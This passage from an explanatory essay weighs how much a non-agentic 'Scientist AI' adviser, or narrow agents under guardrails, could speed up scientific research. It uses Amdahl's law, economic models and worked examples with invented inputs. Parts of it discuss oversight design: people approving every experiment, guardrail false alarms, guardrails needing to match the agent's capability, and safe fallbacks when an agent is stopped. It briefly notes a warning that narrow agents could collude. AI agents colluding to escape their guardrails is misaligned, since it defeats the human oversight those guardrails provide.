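The safest arrangement is for people to choose every experiment. How much this slows research depends almost entirely on how long each experiment takes. If a researcher needs four hours to notice a result, read the system's advice and approve the next step, that adds 0.05 percent to the length of a year-long trial and 17 percent to that of a day-long robot experiment. A one-minute simulation would take 241 times as long.

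Researchers could recover much of this time by approving several steps at once. If someone approves a plan for 100 simulations, including what to do after each result, the series takes 340 minutes instead of about 17 days. The plan could also include steps that are useless alone, such as comparing the scans before inspecting the software. But people are less likely to check every branch of a longer plan, and an unexpected result would still have to wait for a person.

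Inspectable code could run the loop without these waits. The guardrail would need at least two extra estimates for each answer: the risk of harm if the system releases it and the risk if it doesn't. Making them should take far less time than most experiments. False alarms would probably cause more delay. If the guardrail wrongly stopped 2 percent of steps, an overnight run of 100 steps would have only a 13 percent chance of finishing uninterrupted. Code that looks only one or two steps ahead would also waste some experiments, as the system in the scan example wastes breathing tests. For quick and harmless experiments, running a few dozen extra tests may take fewer resources than training a planner.

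The fastest option is to let narrow agents act under a guardrail. Such an agent could learn to plan many steps ahead and fix problems as they arise, so the main delays would be safety checks and occasional stops. But Bengio's group says a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it supervises. A laboratory would therefore need a strong Predictor before it could safely use a strong agent, and would have to pay to run both. The group also warns that narrow agents could collude.

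Stopping an agent isn't always safe either. The July analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is usually true for a system that only gives advice, but a robot that stops halfway through heating a reactive mixture may cause an accident. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent needs a conservative action to fall back on, which for the robot might mean turning off the heat and opening a valve. Engineers would have to work out such a fallback for each apparatus, so narrow agents make the most sense for experiments that a laboratory repeats many times.

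## How large the speedup could be

Bengio's group does not seem to have published an estimate of how much Scientist AI would speed up research. Bengio and colleagues list helping to accelerate science among its main uses but give no number, and LawZero wrote in a job advertisement only that non-agentic AI "could be used to accelerate scientific discovery". Any estimate has to come from forecasts about other kinds of AI or from a calculation.

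The best-known forecasts come from AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a roughly tenfold speedup. Buntz's *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science division, hopes for a speedup of about fivefold. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* cites a bolder claim from FutureHouse, the nonprofit behind Robin, that its newer system, Kosmos, does six months of research in a day. The claim is based on early users' estimates.

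These figures measure different things. FutureHouse compares time spent on work that a computer can do, while Amodei predicts what a whole field will achieve. Weil supported his figure with solutions to open mathematical problems, which need no laboratory. The mathematician Terence Tao described those problems as the "lowest hanging fruit". None of the three figures is an estimate for a system that only advises.

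### What sets the pace of research

Blekhman argues that thinking is rarely the bottleneck in biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and the application may fail. Recruiting patients can take years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some disease models give no useful results until the mice have aged. Reviews by ethics boards, safety committees and university lawyers add months, shared instruments have waiting lists, and peer review can add years. Scientist AI might choose the lung scan in an afternoon, but hospital approval would still take months.

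Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that set out to remove these delays. It says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman counts only one of the laboratory's six modules as AI, although another is machine learning infrastructure. He concludes that the speed came from reorganizing the laboratory, and that universities and funders would have to do something similar.

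Other writers also see experiments and data as limits. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* considers automating chip research, robotics and biomedicine, and finds that the most likely limit is how fast laboratories can run experiments. The Institute for Progress thinks many fields still lack the measurements that AI models need. It recommends robotic laboratories for testing a known range of conditions, but notes that many important discoveries came from new ways of measuring or from pursuing an unexpected result.

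Amodei accepts that such limits exist. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his essay, lists five: experiments take real time, some data don't exist yet, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws can't be broken. He still predicts a large speedup because he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. He and Blekhman disagree mainly about how quickly the slow parts of research can change.

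Faster projects might not mean faster progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) describe a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists publish more and more papers without a matching increase in breakthroughs. They blame academic incentives that predate AI, and worry that AI will widen the gap by making it easier to write papers and spread errors. A forecast based on paper counts could then show a large speedup even while scientific progress slowed.

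How much this limits Scientist AI depends on how researchers' time divides between thinking and everything else, and good measurements of that are hard to find. The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites American and OECD statistics that put labor at about two thirds of research spending. But that figure measures spending rather than time, and it includes technicians' routine work, such as feeding mice, as well as theorists' work. Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years in total, but how that time is divided is less clear.

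### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer science, where it describes how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up one part of it. If that part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

Speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before.

Buntz reports that Anthropic's Claude cut the time the drug company Novo Nordisk needed to draft a clinical study report from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, a speedup of about 10,000 times. If the drug took ten years to develop and everything else had to wait for the draft, those ten weeks would be about 2 percent of the total. Saving them would make the whole process only 1.02 times as fast, and experts would still have to check the draft.

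Blekhman applies the law to research. If reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses took 5 percent of a project's time, he writes, making them 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 percent. The 5 percent is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the project will need the same experiments however good the hypotheses are. Proponents' main claim is that better hypotheses and better choices would reduce the number of experiments needed. If so, faster thinking could also shorten the experimental work.

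### A project of 100 weeks

The following example uses invented inputs and accounts for both effects. A laboratory project takes 100 weeks, of which 15 go to hypotheses, 10 to designing experiments, 55 to running them and 20 to analyzing the results.

The adviser is a Scientist AI that works as its designers hope. It makes the first two stages five times faster, but analysis only twice as fast, because people still have to clean the data and run the software. The agent does all the thinking 20 times faster. Each stage below is in weeks:

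| Case | Hypotheses | Design | Experiments | Analysis | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 15 | 10 | 55 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Adviser | 3 | 2 | 55 | 10 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Adviser, with half the experiments | 3 | 2 | 27.5 | 10 | 42.5 | 2.4 |
| Agent, with half the experiments | 0.75 | 0.5 | 27.5 | 1 | about 30 | 3.4 |
| Agent, with half the experiments, all run on a computer | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

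In the last case, the agent also finishes the experiments ten times faster, because it can start each computation as soon as the previous one ends and fix crashes overnight.

With physical experiments, the agent finishes about 13 weeks before the adviser. Nine of those weeks come from analysis, so a laboratory using the adviser could close much of the gap by automating its routine data processing with ordinary software. Halving the experiments saves 27.5 weeks, about twice as much as replacing the adviser with the agent. With computational experiments, the agent takes 5 weeks and the adviser 42.5, so the agent is 8.5 times faster. Agency therefore speeds up computational research much more than research whose pace depends on materials and patients, where it helps fairly little.

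### Changing the inputs

The result depends heavily on how much of the project consists of experiments. In the next table, the other stages keep their relative sizes, and both systems halve the time spent on physical experiments:

| Weeks of experiments out of 100 | Speedup with adviser | Speedup with agent | How many times faster the agent is than the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.06 |
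| 55 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

A long clinical trial would resemble the first row, where even an agent that thought infinitely fast would be only about 7 percent faster than the adviser.

The assumption that the number of experiments halves may be too generous. The only published comparison that gives an acceleration factor over human experts puts it at 1.3. At that factor, the work would take 57 weeks with the adviser and 45 with the agent, for speedups of 1.7 and 2.2. Cutting experiments also saves time only if they would have run one after another. A trial with half as many patients may finish recruiting sooner, but researchers still have to follow each patient for a year.

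The comparison also depends on how well each system chooses experiments. If the adviser halves the number of experiments and the agent doesn't reduce it, the adviser finishes in 42.5 weeks and the agent in 57. This could happen if the Predictor gave more reliable probabilities than agents do. The reverse is just as possible on present evidence, in which case the agent would finish in 30 weeks and the adviser in 70.

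Mistakes can also cancel the agent's advantage. Suppose poor judgment sometimes forces the agent to restart a project, while the people working with the adviser always catch mistakes in time. With physical experiments, the agent loses its lead if about 30 percent of its attempts fail. With computational experiments, it stays ahead until about 88 percent fail, because another attempt takes only five weeks. The early research agents' tendency to give up on good ideas too soon would therefore be a much bigger problem in hospital research than in computational research.

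Institutional delays reduce every speedup in the example. If the project first has to wait 65 weeks for a grant, in the middle of Blekhman's range, it takes 165 weeks without AI. The adviser then makes it 1.5 times faster, and the agent makes it 1.7 times faster. The agent with computational experiments makes it 2.4 times faster, down from 20 times without the wait.

On the other hand, fixing the delays that Blekhman complains about would make agents more valuable. If a reorganized laboratory ran its physical experiments ten times faster, the halved experiments would take 2.75 weeks with either system. The work would take about 18 weeks in total with the adviser and 5 with the agent. Most of those 18 weeks would go to people reading, deciding and cleaning data, which hardly mattered when a mouse colony took months to breed.

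### When a laboratory can move its money

Amdahl's law describes a fixed sequence of steps, but a laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. Jones includes this reallocation in an economic model where a research budget pays for many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The model calculates how much progress each dollar produces.

The size of the speedup depends on how the tasks combine. Jones explains this with two equally important inputs that both start at 1. If one grows without limit, their geometric mean, which is based on multiplying them, also grows without limit, but their harmonic mean, the kind of average in Amdahl's law, never exceeds 2. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, a researcher's blog post, concludes that the weakest of four stages of science limits the whole. However, its model multiplies the productivity of the stages,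 so doubling any one doubles the result, however weak the others are, and there is no ceiling.

Jones thinks the harmonic mean is closer to how research works. He cites a 2019 study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which estimated that the median field was close to the harmonic mean. That study looked at differences between people rather than machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. He also points out that computers already do some research tasks vastly faster than people. A calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand now takes a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much.

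Suppose machines and materials account for one third of spending and people for the other two thirds. If everything in the first group became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.5. The laboratory could then spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which would give another factor of 1.5, for a total speedup of 2.25. If AI could improve only half of the first group, because the rest consists of items such as buildings and microscopes, the total speedup would be at most 1.44.

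The limit rises quickly once AI takes over work that people do now. If r is the share of human tasks left to people, and everything else becomes infinitely productive, the model gives

Maximum speedup = 1 / (r × 2/3)²

An AI that did a quarter of human research tasks could make progress at most four times faster per dollar. The limit would be 9 times faster if it did half of the tasks, and 225 times faster if it did 90 percent. Amodei's tenfold speedup would therefore require AI to do slightly more than half of what researchers do now. Jones writes that if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, even millions of AI geniuses couldn't achieve that speedup.

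This is a strong reason to doubt that Scientist AI alone could speed up research tenfold. People would still prepare the samples, run the experiments and carry out most of its advice, which is probably more than half of the work in most laboratories. The model's limits may also be too high for medicine, because spending more on technicians can't shorten a year of follow-up.

Jones's figures describe the initial effect of a sudden improvement in AI. He thinks the evidence on economic growth and computer chips suggests that each discovery makes the next one harder to find, in which case the gain will shrink over time. But he warns against dismissing small speedups. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, about 1.4 times the old rate, living standards in 150 years would be roughly 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times.

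Researchers could replace the invented inputs in such calculations with measured ones. Jones suggests listing the tasks in a field, comparing AI with people on each, and testing how much a weak result on one task holds back the rest. The benchmark PaperBench already comes close to such a list for replicating machine learning papers. It divides the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best system in 2025 managed 21 percent of them. Current systems would presumably do much better. A similar list for lung research would have to include recruiting patients and handling tissue, and it would show how much of the work an adviser could affect.

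### When the experiments are computations

The agent's largest advantage in the example depends on the assumption that it completes computational experiments ten times faster. Part of the time these experiments take is spent waiting for people to notice that a run has ended, fix any error and start the next one, and an agent can remove most of these delays. The processors are busy for the rest of the time, which an agent can't shorten just by working faster. If the processors were busy for half of the 27.5 weeks, the agent would need at least 16 weeks in total, and its speedup would be about 6 instead of 20.

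A similar limit appears in a debate about AI research, where nearly all experiments run on computers. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* models progress as needing both ideas and computing power for experiments. Using an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can substitute machines for workers, it finds that AI software could improve at most six times faster, however many ideas AI supplied. The model's formula gives a matching figure of 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, if ideas and experiments start out equally important. But the post notes that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself, and manufacturing may be a poor guide to it.

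Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such research could go faster, because better AI could produce still better AI, and this feedback might outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If so, a single calculation like the one above would understate what agents could do, because the agent running the tenth project would be better than the one that ran the first. An adviser could contribute to this feedback, but people would have to write and test each improvement it suggested.

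Non-agentic tools can speed up the computing itself. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* describes Samudra, a neural network that predicts the state of the ocean 1,000 times faster than traditional models. A climate researcher could use it with an adviser as easily as with an agent. If a similar tool made the example's computations ten times faster for both, the adviser would finish in about 18 weeks, a speedup of 5.6, and the agent would finish in 5 weeks. That would remove most of the adviser's original disadvantage, though the agent would still be 3.6 times faster.

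### What the length of one project leaves out

Most laboratories run several projects at once, so the number they finish in a year can matter more than how long each one takes. Suppose a laboratory has a single scanner, and every project uses it for 55 weeks. With enough staff, the researchers can plan the next project while the current one is using the scanner, so they finish one every 55 weeks. Faster thinking doesn't change that rate, but halving the scanning time each project needs doubles it, whether the AI is an adviser or an agent.

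If researchers are scarce and scanners plentiful, the agent has the advantage over the adviser. The adviser cuts the 45 weeks of thinking in each project to 15, so the same people can handle three times as many projects. The agent cuts them to just over two, so the same people could handle 20 times as many with enough scanners. A university group with a few overworked analysts would therefore gain more from using the agent instead of the adviser than a group waiting for a scanner would.

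People also need time to understand the results. If the agent finishes a computational project in five weeks and its users then spend three weeks reading and checking its work, the speedup drops from 20 to 12.5. They could skip the checking for a routine calculation, but probably not for a result that would decide whether patients receive a drug. The adviser's users follow the work as it happens, so they might need less time at the end. However, the example already counts much of their reading in the earlier stages.

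Choosing better projects could matter more than finishing them sooner. If one project in ten leads to a useful treatment, a laboratory working alone spends 1,000 weeks of project time per success. With the adviser and half the experiments, that falls to 425 weeks. If the adviser's probabilities also help the laboratory avoid enough bad projects to raise the success rate to two in ten, it falls to about 213 weeks, a 4.7-fold improvement over working alone. Amdahl's law doesn't limit the gain from avoiding bad projects, because skipping a project saves all the time it would have taken. An agent could offer the same benefit if its judgment were as good, and either system could do harm by steering every laboratory towards the same few topics.

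Without AI, some discoveries might come decades later or never. If the lung disease is two diseases and doctors would have confused them for another 30 years, a system that noticed the difference would have saved those years, even if the study confirming it took the full 100 weeks. The example can't give a speedup figure for such a discovery because there is no project without AI to compare it with.
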